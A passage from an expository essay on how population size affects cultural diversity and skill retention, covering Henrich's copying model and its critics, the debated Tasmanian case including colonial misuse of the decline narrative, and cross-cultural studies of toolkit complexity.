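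Effective size alone also isn't enough to predict what happens when people prefer some variants to others. In simulations, Premo (2016), *Effective Population Size and the Effects of Demography on Cultural Diversity*, found that such selection weakens the link between a population's head count and its diversity. This matters for values because people often adopt or reject them for reasons. If arguments persuade everyone in a small colony to reject slavery, the colony loses a view, but drift isn't the cause.

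### Can culture recover from a bottleneck?

Deffner and colleagues, citing Fogarty and Kandler, remark that culture might recover from a bottleneck much faster than genes do. Fogarty and Kandler argue that innovation is probably faster than genetic mutation and that people can invent things in response to a particular problem. They also say that researchers understand little about how bottlenecks affect culture, so rapid recovery is reasonable to expect but not established.

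Frequent innovation can quickly restore variety after a bottleneck. Suppose a bottleneck leaves everybody with the same variant, the population returns at once to 1,000, and one learner in ten innovates in each generation. After ten generations, two people chosen at random would have about an 88% chance of having different variants. If the innovation rate were one in 100,000, which is closer to the rate of genetic mutation, the chance would be about 0.02%.

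Deffner and colleagues use this innovation rate of one in ten to estimate that the population with an effective size of 92 would have about 41 variants, against 223 in the steady population of 500. By the same arithmetic, a population that has recovered to 1,000 people would gain about 100 new variants in every generation. The estimate of 41 therefore fits a population that stays at about 92 people, but greatly understates the variety in one that has already recovered. Innovation restores variety, but it may not bring back the variants that the bottleneck removed.

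### When would a small group not drift?

In the Wright–Fisher model, everyone copies perfectly, but views still disappear when nobody happens to learn from the people who hold them. An accurate written record can help because later generations can take up a view from it that no living person holds, provided that they read the record and take it seriously. Fogarty and Kandler note that people can also deliberately keep ideas they expect to need.

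Deliberate teaching can stop drift completely or make it as fast as possible. If each of ten people trains one successor, all ten have equal influence, *σ*² is zero, and no view disappears. If one of the ten trains all the successors, only that person's view survives. A small group that wants to preserve its variety of views therefore needs people with minority views to train successors too.

Conformity, a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority, keeps common views stable at the expense of rarer ones. When Deffner and colleagues simulated strong conformity, one variant took over almost the whole population. Effective size dropped at first but then returned to nearly the full head count, because once almost everyone held the same variant, it no longer mattered whom a learner copied. A population can therefore have a high effective size and very little diversity. In a founding group,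 chance may also have decided which view was in the majority, and conformity would then preserve that view.

A steady supply of outside ideas can keep a small group varied, but a single visitor probably can't. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which a migrant's arrival sets off a burst of new combinations of ideas, but if migration is very rare, the number of ideas gradually falls back to its old level. Regular contact prevents this decline, but it also gradually replaces the founders' views. If 5% of learners in each generation copy an outsider instead of a member of the group, only about 36% of the group's views will trace back to its founders after 20 generations, and less than 1% after 100.

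## Why might a smaller population lose difficult skills?

In Henrich's model, from *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person available, but most end up less skilled than that person. In the simplest model of drift, by contrast, learners copy perfectly but choose whom to copy at random. Henrich wanted to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived, but his reasoning applies to any difficult skill that people learn from one another.

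### Copying the best person badly

In a model of canoe building, each person has a score for how well they build. *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far more than live in any one village. In each generation, *N* learners replace the previous *N* people, and every learner copies the best builder from the previous generation.

A typical learner who copies the best builder falls short by *α*, and *β* measures how much the learners' results vary. When a skill is hard, *α* is large. In that case *β* is also large if people go wrong in many different ways, but small if everyone makes the same mistakes.

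Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. A few learners do far better than the rest, so the average shortfall is a little smaller than the typical one. It is *α* − 0.577*β*, where 0.577 is a constant that comes with this curve.

Population size matters because the best of 1,000 people is probably further above average than the best of ten. With a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* people is expected to score *β* ln *N* above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Average skill therefore rises by *β* ln *N*, because everyone learns from the best builder instead of an average one, and falls by *α* − 0.577*β*, because they copy badly. Together, these give the expected change in average skill per generation:

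*β* ln *N* − (*α* − 0.577*β*) = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

If the result is negative, the skill declines. Setting it to zero gives the critical size, below which a population can't maintain the skill:

*N*\* = exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

Suppose that the average builder scores 50, that *α* is 8 and that *β* is 1. The critical size is then about 1,670.

| | 4,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
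| Average score now | 50 | 50 |
| Best builder's expected score | 58.3 | 56.7 |
| Average shortfall in copying | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Next generation's average score | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| Change per generation | +0.87 | −0.74 |

Henrich reached his rough figure of 800 for Tasmania by starting from an estimated 4,000 inhabitants and leaving out children, older people unlikely to take up new practices, and whichever sex did not practise the skill.

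For an easier skill, with *α* at 7, the critical size is about 620, so both populations improve, the larger by 1.87 points per generation and the smaller by 0.26. The same fall in population can therefore make a hard skill decline but only slow the improvement of an easier one. Henrich thought this fitted Tasmania, where stone tools seemed to have improved while other technologies disappeared.

The critical size is very sensitive to difficulty. Raising *α* from 8 to 9 increases it from about 1,670 to about 4,550. Henrich chose his values for illustration and hoped that experimental archaeologists would measure real ones. Without such measurements, the formula can explain how a critical size might arise, but nobody can use it to calculate the critical size for canoes or fish-hooks.

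### Why mistakes can help

Inconsistent copying makes it easier for a population to keep a skill. If *β* were 1.2 instead of 1, the 800 learners in the example would gain 0.71 points per generation instead of losing 0.74. More variation produces more bad canoes but also more lucky improvements, and the next generation copies only the best builder.

In the original example, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the person they copied. The chance that at least one learner will do so is 74% in a group of 4,000 and 24% in a group of 800.

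Luck affects the result, but unlike drift, this process has a preferred direction. In Henrich's model, copying errors lower skill and the choice of teacher raises it. Skill falls or rises depending on which effect is stronger. Over 20 generations, the 800 builders would lose about 15 points, give or take about six.

Henrich doubted that drift alone could explain the loss of useful skills, partly because people who lose a tool by bad luck can invent it again, and because drift has no particular tendency to remove the hardest skills. In his own model, reinvention doesn't help for long because the next generation copies the inventor badly and is too small to make up the loss. He thought drift could operate alongside the process in his model, and suggested that later models combine the two.

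The strength of the effect depends on the assumed distribution. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) replaced the Gumbel distribution with the symmetrical normal distribution. Smaller populations still lost harder skills, but above about 500 people a fall in numbers made little difference. If the two distributions have the same variance, going from 4,000 learners to 800 reduces the best person's expected lead by 1.6 points with the Gumbel distribution and by only about 0.6 with the normal one.

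Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, defended the Gumbel distribution by arguing that repeatedly selecting the best tends to produce it. This is a reason to expect it among the top performers of many populations. But everyone in Henrich's model has copied the same person, so their scores follow the distribution of copying errors, which only measurement could establish. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, likewise object that Henrich gave no reason to use the Gumbel distribution for the results of copying.

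### Learning from parents first

Thousands of people can't realistically all identify the best canoe builder and learn from that one person. *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) uses a less demanding rule. Learners first copy a parent, with the kind of error that Henrich described. They can then learn from another adult whose skill exceeds what they got from their parent. They are more likely to choose a more skilled adult, and they keep the result only if it is an improvement.

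Powell and his co-authors simulated many small groups linked by migration over 100 generations. Skills built up more when groups were closer together or people moved further, and less when the skill was harder. Beyond about 50 groups, adding more made little difference. Migration had the same effect as enlarging an isolated group, especially for hard skills, because it gave each group a wider range of people to learn from. They proposed that this explains why art, ornaments and more elaborate tools appeared at different times in different parts of the world.

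### Does the result depend on copying skilled people?

Both models rely on *payoff-biased copying*, which means learning from people who appear more skilled or successful. Vaesen reran Powell and colleagues' simulation with other rules for choosing the second teacher. When learners chose an adult at random, population size made almost no difference except in groups of fewer than about 50. When they favoured adults of typical skill, it made no difference. Even under the original rule, increasing the population from 250 to 1,000 barely raised the difficulty of the skills it could maintain. In Henrich's formula, by contrast, every doubling of the population adds 0.69*β*, however large the population already is.

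Henrich defended his assumption that people copy the best person by arguing that this rule most favours keeping a skill, so a small population that loses a skill under it would certainly lose the skill under a worse rule. Vaesen accepted this defence in 2012, but in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued that it wasn't enough, because Henrich's result depended on the copying rule.

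They were right about this. If the learners in the canoe example copied people at random, average skill would fall by 7.4 points per generation whatever the population's size, so both the 800 builders and the 4,000 would lose the skill. The defence therefore shows that a small population would lose the skill, but not that it would do so because it is small.

Henrich and colleagues replied that payoff-biased copying doesn't have to be universal. In 2004 Henrich had already considered what happens if learners copy the best person with probability *p* and a parent otherwise. His formula for the change in average skill was then

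*p*[−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)].

According to this formula, learning from parents slows the change but does not affect the critical population size. Population size stops mattering only if *p* is zero, meaning that nobody copies the most skilled person. Henrich and colleagues regard that as a special case with little relevance to real people.

However, the derivation in the appendix to Henrich's 2004 paper includes no error in copying parents, so the formula is correct only if children match their parents' skill on average. If building canoes is hard to learn from an expert, it is probably also hard to learn from a parent. In Powell and colleagues' model, children copy their parents with error too.

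Suppose half of all learners copy their parents and fall short of them by as much as the other learners fall short of the best builder. Average skill among the 4,000 would drop by about 3.3 points in the first generation, whereas Henrich's formula gives a gain of 0.4. The average wouldn't keep falling that fast, because even in families that had learned only from parents for several generations and were far behind, half of the children would copy the best builder and catch up. Eventually, the average would rise or fall at the same rate as the best builder's score.

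The best builder in the next generation will nearly always come from the half who copied the previous best builder, so that half has to contain about 1,670 people and the whole population about 3,350. If only one learner in ten copied the best builder, the critical size would be nearly 17,000. So Henrich and colleagues are right that a modest amount of payoff-biased copying makes population size matter, but learning from parents can greatly raise the critical size.

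Researchers disagree about how much payoff-biased copying there was in past societies. Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies in which people in small-scale societies learned mainly from their parents. They also cite research on Siberian hunter-gatherers, who first learned from their parents and then refined their skills in ways that included experimenting alone and copying peers, the majority or successful people. Henrich and colleagues read the same literature as support for Powell and colleagues' two stages of learning, and add that Aka foragers learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. The Siberian case fits either reading, because it is evidence that some people copied the successful but not that everyone did so for every skill.

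People can also combine payoff-biased copying with conformity. Henrich and colleagues give the example of a young hunter who picks the three best hunters in the community and then does what most of them do. This protects against one expert's peculiarities while still favouring skill. In experiments they cite, people relied more on payoffs when one option was clearly better, and more on conformity when the aim was to match everyone else's choice.

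Henrich and colleagues list many other models in which larger or better-connected populations accumulate more culture. Some relax Henrich's assumptions. In Kobayashi and Aoki's model, generations overlap and each learner can observe only a limited number of people, and both that number and the total population matter. Other models involve different mechanisms. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger populations keep more traits even when people copy at random. This effect comes from drift, which gives no reason to expect hard skills to decline before easy ones. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, small changes in population size have disproportionate effects on the number of traits, mainly because people combine existing ideas into new ones.

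These models are evidence that population size matters in some way, but they add little support for Henrich's particular explanation. Other factors also matter in some of them. According to Andersson and Read, in a 2013 model by Baldini, the size of people's learning networks and the rate of copying errors generally mattered more than total population.

### Is a complex tool the same as a difficult one?

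Researchers usually describe Henrich's theory as being about *cultural complexity*, a disputed term that can mean the number of tool types a society has, the number of parts in a tool, or how hard a skill is to learn. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) points out that models of population size and culture use several such meanings.

In Henrich's equations, complexity can only mean how hard a skill is to learn. Vaesen and colleagues object that he had no good reason to prefer this meaning. Herbert Simon, for example, defined complexity by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes tried to model complexity that way and found that larger populations did better only under some conditions.

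Henrich and colleagues replied that the equations describe skill, and that researchers use "complexity" only when they need something to measure. Counting a tool's parts is reasonable if tools with more parts are harder to learn to make. They also noted that the Querbes model agrees with Henrich's when everyone copies the best person. They argued that in many of the cases where population size made no difference, copying errors were so large that learners ended up with more or less random designs.

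This is a good answer to the objection about definitions, because a theory about difficult skills isn't false just because somebody else uses "complex" differently. But in practice, counting an object's parts can miss how difficult it is to make. Andersson and Read describe round stone beads from Khambhat in India, which have a single part but require a very complex technique. A researcher who counted parts would class them among the simplest objects. Unless part counts track difficulty closely, a correlation between population and part counts, or the lack of one, is weak evidence about Henrich's model.

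Henrich measured a skill's difficulty by the ratio *α*/*β* because it determines the critical population size, but this measure can differ from what people ordinarily mean by difficulty. Vaesen compares a skill with *α* and *β* both at 9 to another with both at 0.1. The average learner falls short by 3.8 points on the first skill and by only 0.04 on the second. Most people would call the second skill much easier, yet both have the same critical size in Henrich's model because their ratios are equal.

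Andersson and Read find a gap in a later step of Henrich's argument. His equations describe how well people perform a skill whose difficulty stays the same, but they don't cover people switching from one tool to another or a tool becoming simpler. Henrich added that part in words, supposing that people end up with simpler technology once they can no longer perform the harder skill well.

In practice, a tool may change as people get worse at making it. A badly made canoe might also be simpler, with fewer joints to get wrong, which would make it easier for the next generation to copy. In the example, 800 learners can maintain any skill with *α* below about 7.3. If the canoe's design became simple enough to bring *α* down from 8 to 7.2, the decline would stop. The population would still end up with a simpler canoe, as Henrich predicted, but it might never lose canoes altogether.

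### Could people practise more or keep using the tool?

Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model treats skill as fixed by whom people copied. Research on expertise has found that practice makes a large difference, so a population that has lost its best teachers could train for longer. In the model, this would lower *α*, and a drop from 8 to about 7.3 would be enough to stop the decline among the 800 canoe builders.

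In his 2004 paper, Henrich accepted that learners of a simple skill might surpass their teachers through experience and experiment. He thought this unlikely for skills like making blowguns and canoes, because there is too much for one person to work out. This is a reason to doubt that practice could replace lost knowledge, but it gives less reason to doubt that an apprentice would copy a good builder more accurately after five years of training than after three.

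In a simulation by Alex Mesoudi, which Henrich and colleagues cite, larger populations developed more complex culture even though each person could learn only a limited amount in a lifetime. If time for learning is scarce, extra years spent on canoes leave less time for something else, perhaps nets or medicine. But some populations may have had time to spare, so the objection about practice still applies to them.

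Vaesen and colleagues also object that Henrich assumes people will switch to something simpler when their skill declines, such as fishing with a hand line instead of a net. They imagine a population that catches 100 fish a day with nets. Disease kills some of its members, the survivors are less skilled, and the catch falls to 90. With fewer people to feed, 90 fish may be enough. The survivors might also trade more, store more food, or keep using nets because that is their tradition.

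These are all sensible responses to a single loss, but in Henrich's model the loss continues. If the population stays below the critical size, each generation makes worse nets than the last. Keeping to tradition doesn't help if nobody can make a net that holds fish. Something else has to stop the decline, such as a recovery in population, more practice or a simpler design. The objection still holds in one respect, because the model can't predict when people would abandon nets or what they would use instead. Those choices depend on costs and benefits that the model leaves out.

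The same critics accuse Powell and colleagues of assuming the reverse, that growing populations always adopt more complex tools. They point out that if people keep adding floats to a harpoon, it eventually becomes harder to use. Henrich and colleagues correctly deny that the simulation makes this assumption, since skill rises in it only because learners prefer skilled teachers. But the simulation tracks a single skill score, so explaining why people began to make ornaments or musical instruments requires a further argument about what they did with greater skill.

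### Were any skills close to the limit?

A fall in population can cause people to lose skills only if they had skills that the larger population could barely maintain. Andersson and Read imagine a population of 20,000 whose skills are all easy enough for 20 people to maintain. If it fell to 5,000, the population would lose none of them.

They argue that hunter-gatherers were generally in this position. Forager groups usually have tens of members and largely support themselves, so nearly every adult has to master the skills the group depends on. If *β* is 1, a group of 20 can maintain only skills with *α* up to about 3.6. If each group really maintained its skills on its own, none of those skills would be harder than that, and losing contact with thousands of other people would put none of them at risk.

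Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Ache foragers in Paraguay learn from networks that extend well beyond their own camp. If so, the relevant population size, *N*, is much larger than the camp, and the camp may depend on outsiders to keep its hardest skills. Andersson and Read accept that foragers sometimes interact a lot with other groups, but doubt that this is the kind of contact that passes on sophisticated skills. Learning such a skill takes close and repeated contact with a skilled person, and meeting someone at an occasional gathering may not be enough.

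This objection is harder to dismiss than the one about definitions because it concerns *N*, on which everything else depends. *N* may be the population of a whole region if a visitor can learn the technique in a few days, but only a few dozen people if learning it takes years beside one teacher. *N* could therefore differ between skills in the same society.

Andersson and Read think that Henrich's mechanism may matter more where people specialise. A town of 10,000 might have only 30 potters, who learn only from one another, so the survival of a difficult glaze would depend on those 30 people. A large society can therefore contain many small populations of learners, each of which may be close to the limit of the skills it can maintain.

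They reject what they call the strong interpretation, in which population size is the main cause of cultural complexity, but accept that it may be one of several causes, along with environmental risk, teaching and the accuracy of copying. Henrich and colleagues likewise write that nobody expects population to be the only factor, though they expect it to be important in many cases. How many can't be determined from the equations alone, because *α*, *β* and *N* all have to come from observation.

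## What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich built his model to explain Tasmania, where a few thousand people lived cut off from everyone else for about 10,000 years. If small, isolated populations lose hard-to-learn skills, the Tasmanians should have lost some.

People first walked to Tasmania across a plain that low seas had exposed. Henrich put their arrival at about 34,000 years ago, but newer evidence has pushed the date back. Morse (2024), in *Study suggests Tasmanian Aboriginal people managed Country using fire thousands of years*, reports that researchers found from charcoal and pollen in a nearby island's mud that people were using fire to shape the landscape more than 41,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, the sea covered the plain and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. Tasmanians then had no known contact with outsiders until Europeans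 arrived.

### The case for a decline

The archaeologist Rhys Jones, who excavated at Rocky Cape in the north-west, argued that Tasmanian culture had slowly declined after the sea rose. According to *A triumph of human resilience* (McShane, 2025), a review of Shayne Breen's history *First Tasmanians*, Jones thought that Tasmanians had a far simpler toolkit than mainlanders, had given up eating scale fish and had lost the ability to make fire.

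In *Calories and Bytes*, Jones (1978) used colonial journals and other early accounts to estimate that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania, in 80 bands of about 50 within nine larger tribes. He described toolmaking as information that each generation passes to the next, and remarked that information in a closed system tends towards disorder. Henrich's idea of copying error explains how this could happen.

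Henrich, who took much of his evidence from Jones, wrote that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans came, while people across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more. Tasmanian men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs.

The clearest loss is bone tools, which Tasmanians were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago (Henrich also gives 3,800), and no early European account mentions one.

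Fish bones show a similar decline. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish seem to have supplied about 21% of the meat people ate, second only to seals. Fish bones then became rarer, and they disappeared from sites all over the island about 3,800 years ago. Europeans later caught large numbers of fish there and offered them to Tasmanians, who refused them with disgust but readily accepted other things.

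Not everything declined. Stone tools became smaller and finer, and people made them from stone that came from further away.

### Lost, or never there?

Henrich lists many missing technologies besides bone tools and fishing, but he writes that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" them. For most of them, he gives no direct evidence of a loss.

| | Evidence that Tasmanians once had it | When Europeans arrived |
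|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Tools from several excavations | None recorded |
| Fishing | Fish bones, which may have come from seals' stomachs | None recorded |
| Warm clothing | Indirect: the ice-age climate, and bone tools suited to making it | Loose wallaby skins, with grease and ochre on bare skin |
| Nets, fish traps, fish-hooks, barbed spears, spear-throwers, boomerangs, tools with separate handles | None from Tasmania itself | None recorded |

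Wood, skin and fibre rarely survive for thousands of years, so early Tasmanians could have had nets and boomerangs that left no trace. But mainlanders could also have invented some of these tools after the rising sea cut Tasmania off. Henrich himself thinks people at Bass Point, on the mainland coast, probably changed from fishing spears to shell fish-hooks within roughly the past 4,000 years, in which case Tasmanians had no shell fish-hooks to lose.

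Henrich finds the absence of these things equally puzzling whether Tasmanians lost them or never had them, since other foragers on cool coasts depended on fishing. His model can explain both cases, because it predicts that skills also improve more slowly in a small population. But a shortage of inventors and neighbours could also explain why people never acquired a tool, so only a skill that people had and then lost can be evidence that bad copying destroyed it.

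### Were bone points hard to make?

In Henrich's model, a fall in population puts the hardest skills at risk first. Vaesen and colleagues therefore compared what Tasmanians gave up with what they kept. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have abandoned, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians who no longer made bone points still wove baskets and built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make.

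Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women pulled through cold water as they swam alongside. Even a crude bark canoe, though, is probably harder to make than a sharpened bone.

Henrich reports that the number, variety and quality of bone tools all fell gradually. This fits his explanation, that people were copying the tools badly, slightly better than the explanation that people just needed them less. Bad copying should have made the tools cruder before they disappeared, but if people had needed them less, they could have made fewer without making them worse. The evidence isn't decisive, because people also take less trouble over tools that no longer matter much.

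Using the tools may also have been harder than making them. Wear on similar tools from elsewhere, and the customs of mainland Australians, suggest that Tasmanians used some of them to make warm clothing. In that case the important loss was tailoring, which is left out when bone points are compared with canoes. But Henrich infers the early clothing from the tools and the ice-age cold, not from any garment.

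Vaesen and colleagues also point out that after Tasmanians gave up bone points, they mined, processed and distributed ochre, made necklaces from pierced shells and human bones, and performed funeral rites. They passed on much of their knowledge through songs, dances and stories. George Augustus Robinson, who travelled among them around 1830 to move them off the island, often mentioned their creation myths in his diaries. Vaesen and colleagues have no doubt that many of the songs, dances and stories were harder to learn than making a bone point.

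This is plausible, although nobody has measured it. It is good evidence that about 4,000 people could have a rich ritual and oral culture after 10,000 years of isolation. It doesn't show that any particular song or belief lasted that long, because the people Robinson met may have been singing songs their grandparents composed. Nobody knows how many older songs had disappeared.

Tasmanians also kept up another demanding practice, burning the land. ANSTO's *Research confirms ancient Tasmania was not a ‘wilderness’ but an Indigenous cultural* describes a study of sediment from Darwin Crater. Tasmania's rainforest did not grow back to the extent it had reached in earlier warm periods, probably because people kept burning it. Rainforest did recover that far in New Zealand, which people reached much later. McShane also cites Breen's argument that patchwork burning created well-stocked hunting and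 gathering grounds all over the island. The burning doesn't show whether Tasmanians could start a fire from scratch, since they could have carried burning sticks from place to place. But the evidence that they couldn't comes from a few ambiguous historical accounts.

### Why did they stop eating fish?

Tasmanians may never have fished at all. Bassett argued in 2004 that the sizes and kinds of fish at Rocky Cape match what seals swallow, so the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich asks why seal bones then continue up to the time of European contact when fish bones do not. That's a fair question, but his case doesn't depend on the answer, because if Tasmanians never fished, he would count fishing among the things they never developed. Breen thinks people have made far too much of the dispute, and McShane says that Jones and others conceded the point.

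If Tasmanians once fished, lost skill can't fully explain why they stopped eating fish. Someone who doesn't know how to catch fish has no reason to be disgusted by fish that another person has caught. Tasmanians must also have acquired a distaste for fish or a rule against eating it. This distaste or rule may have been why they stopped fishing, or it may have developed over the thousands of years when nobody ate fish.

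Other researchers have argued that giving up fish and warm clothing made sense. Allen suggested that seals and muttonbirds were better food for people at that latitude. Vanderwal suggested that, as the climate cooled, grease and ochre may have protected people from the weather better than clothes did.

Dwight Read's *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) argued that Henrich's model fits neither Tasmanian archaeology nor what anthropologists have observed among hunter-gatherers. In his view, Tasmanians had tools good enough for what they needed to do. Developing a skill takes time, and people may stop spending that time when they change how they get food or adopt a different technology. Read thought this was a more likely reason for losing a skill than a shortage of experts to imitate. His later objections, made with Andersson, concerned how foragers learn.

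Henrich objects that explanations like Allen's and Vanderwal's deal with one oddity at a time. He argues that explaining the whole pattern would require showing that barbed spears, nets, bone tools, good boats, winter clothing and every way of catching every kind of fish were bad choices throughout Tasmania for thousands of years. That would be hard to show if Tasmanians had once had all these things and dropped them, but there would be much less to show if they only ever had a few of them.

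### The comparison with Tierra del Fuego

Henrich's best reply to the argument from climate is to compare the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. These two peoples lived about ten degrees further south, in a similarly windy maritime climate, and also relied on seals, birds, shellfish and land animals.

Their equipment was far more elaborate. They had bows and arrows, slings, bird snares, seal nets, several kinds of barbed spear, sewn bark canoes with paddles, leggings and moccasins. Making a single bone-tipped arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood. They too greased themselves against the cold, but they also wore clothes. So a harsh coastal climate doesn't make nets, bone tools and fitted clothing useless.

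The comparison is less helpful in explaining why the two peoples differed. According to Henrich, Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north. Their baskets, cradles and clothing resembled those along the Chilean coast. He sees this as support for his model, in which contact gives learners better experts to copy. But contact also lets people adopt their neighbours' inventions, which would produce the same difference even if Tasmanians had never lost a skill.

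### Did the sea cut Tasmanians off from their teachers?

Henrich's explanation works only if the rising sea reduced the number of people who learned from one another. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), a reply to Read, he accepts that his model can't explain the losses if the people of Tasmania had no links with the mainland before the flood.

He argues that such links are likely because skills spread over large areas among other foragers. He also gives evidence of contact between Tasmanian groups. Once people on the island had dogs, hunting with them spread quickly. About 2,500 years ago people were using fine stone from a quarry 80 kilometres away, and they carried natural glass from one source over an area of 15,000 square kilometres.

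This is good evidence that goods and at least one new practice moved around the island, but much weaker evidence that people had learned difficult crafts from mainlanders thousands of years earlier. People can trade stone without learning how to work it. Jones also described members of each tribe as cooperating and marrying among themselves, but as uncooperative or even hostile towards outsiders. Most tribes had about 450 members. If crafts rarely spread between tribes, and one person in five was a potential learner, as in Henrich's estimate for the whole island, each group of learners had only about 90 people, and the flood would hardly have changed that number.

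The period before the flood is still poorly understood. Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)* that 50 years of systematic work have produced many ice-age discoveries in the south-west but no indisputable site of that age in the east. The first people to arrive walked into the north-east, so archaeologists lack secure evidence from an area where contact with the mainland might have left traces.

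The long delay before bone tools disappeared doesn't settle the question either. People kept making them for at least 6,500 years after the sea rose, or about 260 generations of 25 years. In the earlier canoe example, 800 learners would lose all of their average skill in about 68 generations. A slightly easier skill, with *α* at 7.45 instead of 8, would last about 260. Since nobody has measured *α* or *β* for Tasmanian bone tools, the model can fit either a quick loss or a slow one.

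### Where the dispute stands

In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read answered Henrich's reply. He said that Henrich had relied on an invalid assumption when he applied the model to hunter-gatherers' tools, and still hadn't dealt with the mismatch between the model's predictions and the observations. He did not fault the mathematics. Read (2012) again concluded that the Tasmanian data do not support the model.

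When Vaesen and colleagues renewed the criticism in 2016, Henrich and colleagues answered many of their objections but left Tasmania for a separate paper, because a reply would need a detailed review of the evidence. They added that little in the theory depends on this one example. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, which other evidence might support, but it doesn't answer the objection about bone points. Anyone who wants to rely on Tasmania still has to answer that objection.

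Other researchers have repeated both versions. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, an article about Japanese monkeys, states as fact that Tasmanians lost valuable skills, apparently because rising seas caused a population bottleneck. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* follows Vaesen and colleagues and lists clothes among the complex things that Tasmanians still made, whereas Henrich counts warm clothing among the main losses.

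### How people used the story of decline

Europeans called Tasmanians primitive long before anyone excavated Rocky Cape. In 1819, 16 years after British colonisation began, William Charles Wentworth described them as even more "barbarous and uncivilised" than mainland Aboriginal people, citing their lack of fishing, canoes and spear-throwers. Jones quoted this passage in his 1978 lecture and criticised the European habit of seeing Aboriginal life as chaos. But in 1977 he had asked whether isolation would have doomed Tasmanians to a "slow strangulation of the mind" even if Europeans had never come.

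Jones brought his argument to a wide audience in Tom Haydon's 1978 film *The Last Tasmanian*, which portrayed Aboriginal Tasmanians as extinct. McShane recounts that Aboriginal Tasmanians led protests against the film in Hobart, Melbourne and Sydney, but that its international distribution kept the story of a doomed race in circulation. Many viewers took it to mean that Tasmanians would have died out anyway, which obscures the fact that colonists took the land by force. The government declared martial law in the late 1820s, and in 1830 it tried to drive the remaining Aboriginal people into one corner of the island. Robinson then set out to remove the survivors.

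Their descendants live in Tasmania today. According to AustLit, Rebe Taylor argues in *Into the Heart of Tasmania* that Jones and an earlier researcher, Ernest Westlake, overlooked signs of this survival in their own findings. In the foreword to *Aboriginal Heritage of the Tasmanian Wilderness World Heritage Area (TWWHA)*, the Aboriginal Heritage Council writes that archaeology complements stories and traditions that families have passed down. Over several decades, Aboriginal Tasmanians have built a composite language, palawa kani, from historical records and fragments of living memory, and some now speak it fluently.

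Claims about lost culture still have practical consequences. McShane notes that Aboriginal Tasmanians can't claim rights under native title law because they can't show that they have continuously practised traditional laws and customs. Colonisation interrupted that practice, and a writer who confuses this interruption with a supposed decline thousands of years earlier blames isolation for what colonists did.

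Henrich avoids part of this mistake. He assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and he rejects both a general "devolution" of Tasmanian culture and Jones's phrase about the mind. But he and his critics depend on records that Europeans made around the time of colonisation, some written by the man who was removing the people he described. These records are better evidence for the songs and tools they mention than for the absence of anything they leave out.

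### How much weight can the case bear?

The disappearance of bone tools is the best evidence of a lasting loss. Tasmanians made them for many thousands of years, then stopped, and apparently nobody took up the craft again in the next 3,500 years. This counts against the idea that a small population will always reinvent what it loses. But it doesn't show that the population was too small to keep the skill, because people may have stopped when they no longer needed the tools.

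Experiments could test whether novices find bone points easier to make than bark canoes, as Vaesen and colleagues expect. If so, Henrich's explanation would hold only if the hard part was what people did with the points.

Tasmania offers even less support for the idea that isolation erodes values. Archaeologists can date a bone point, but they have no record of what Tasmanians believed 10,000 years ago to compare with the myths that Robinson heard. The closest evidence of a change in values is the refusal to eat fish. If Tasmanians had once eaten fish, this would be a new aversion that the whole island came to share.

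## Do larger or better-connected populations have more complex cultures?

Tasmania is a single, disputed case, so researchers have also compared many societies. They usually count the kinds of tools each society uses to get food and the parts in those tools. If population size matters, societies with more people should have more of both.

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the tools that ten groups of Pacific islanders used to get food from the sea around the time Europeans arrived. Larger groups had more kinds of tools and more parts per tool. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16.

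Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding societies from around the world. On a logarithmic scale, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The link remained after they controlled for rainfall and temperature, their rough measures of the risk of food shortages.

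Hunter-gatherers seem to be different. In 2005 Mark Collard and other colleagues studied 20 hunter-gatherer groups and found that environmental risk predicted their toolkits but population size did not. People who may starve if a hunt fails have a good reason to make specialised tools. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a later study of hunter-gatherers in North America that also favoured risk. But risk had no significant effect on the toolkits of the 45 societies in Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2012), *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders*. (Vaesen and colleagues give 45 as the size of the 2013 sample too, apparently by mixing up the two studies.)

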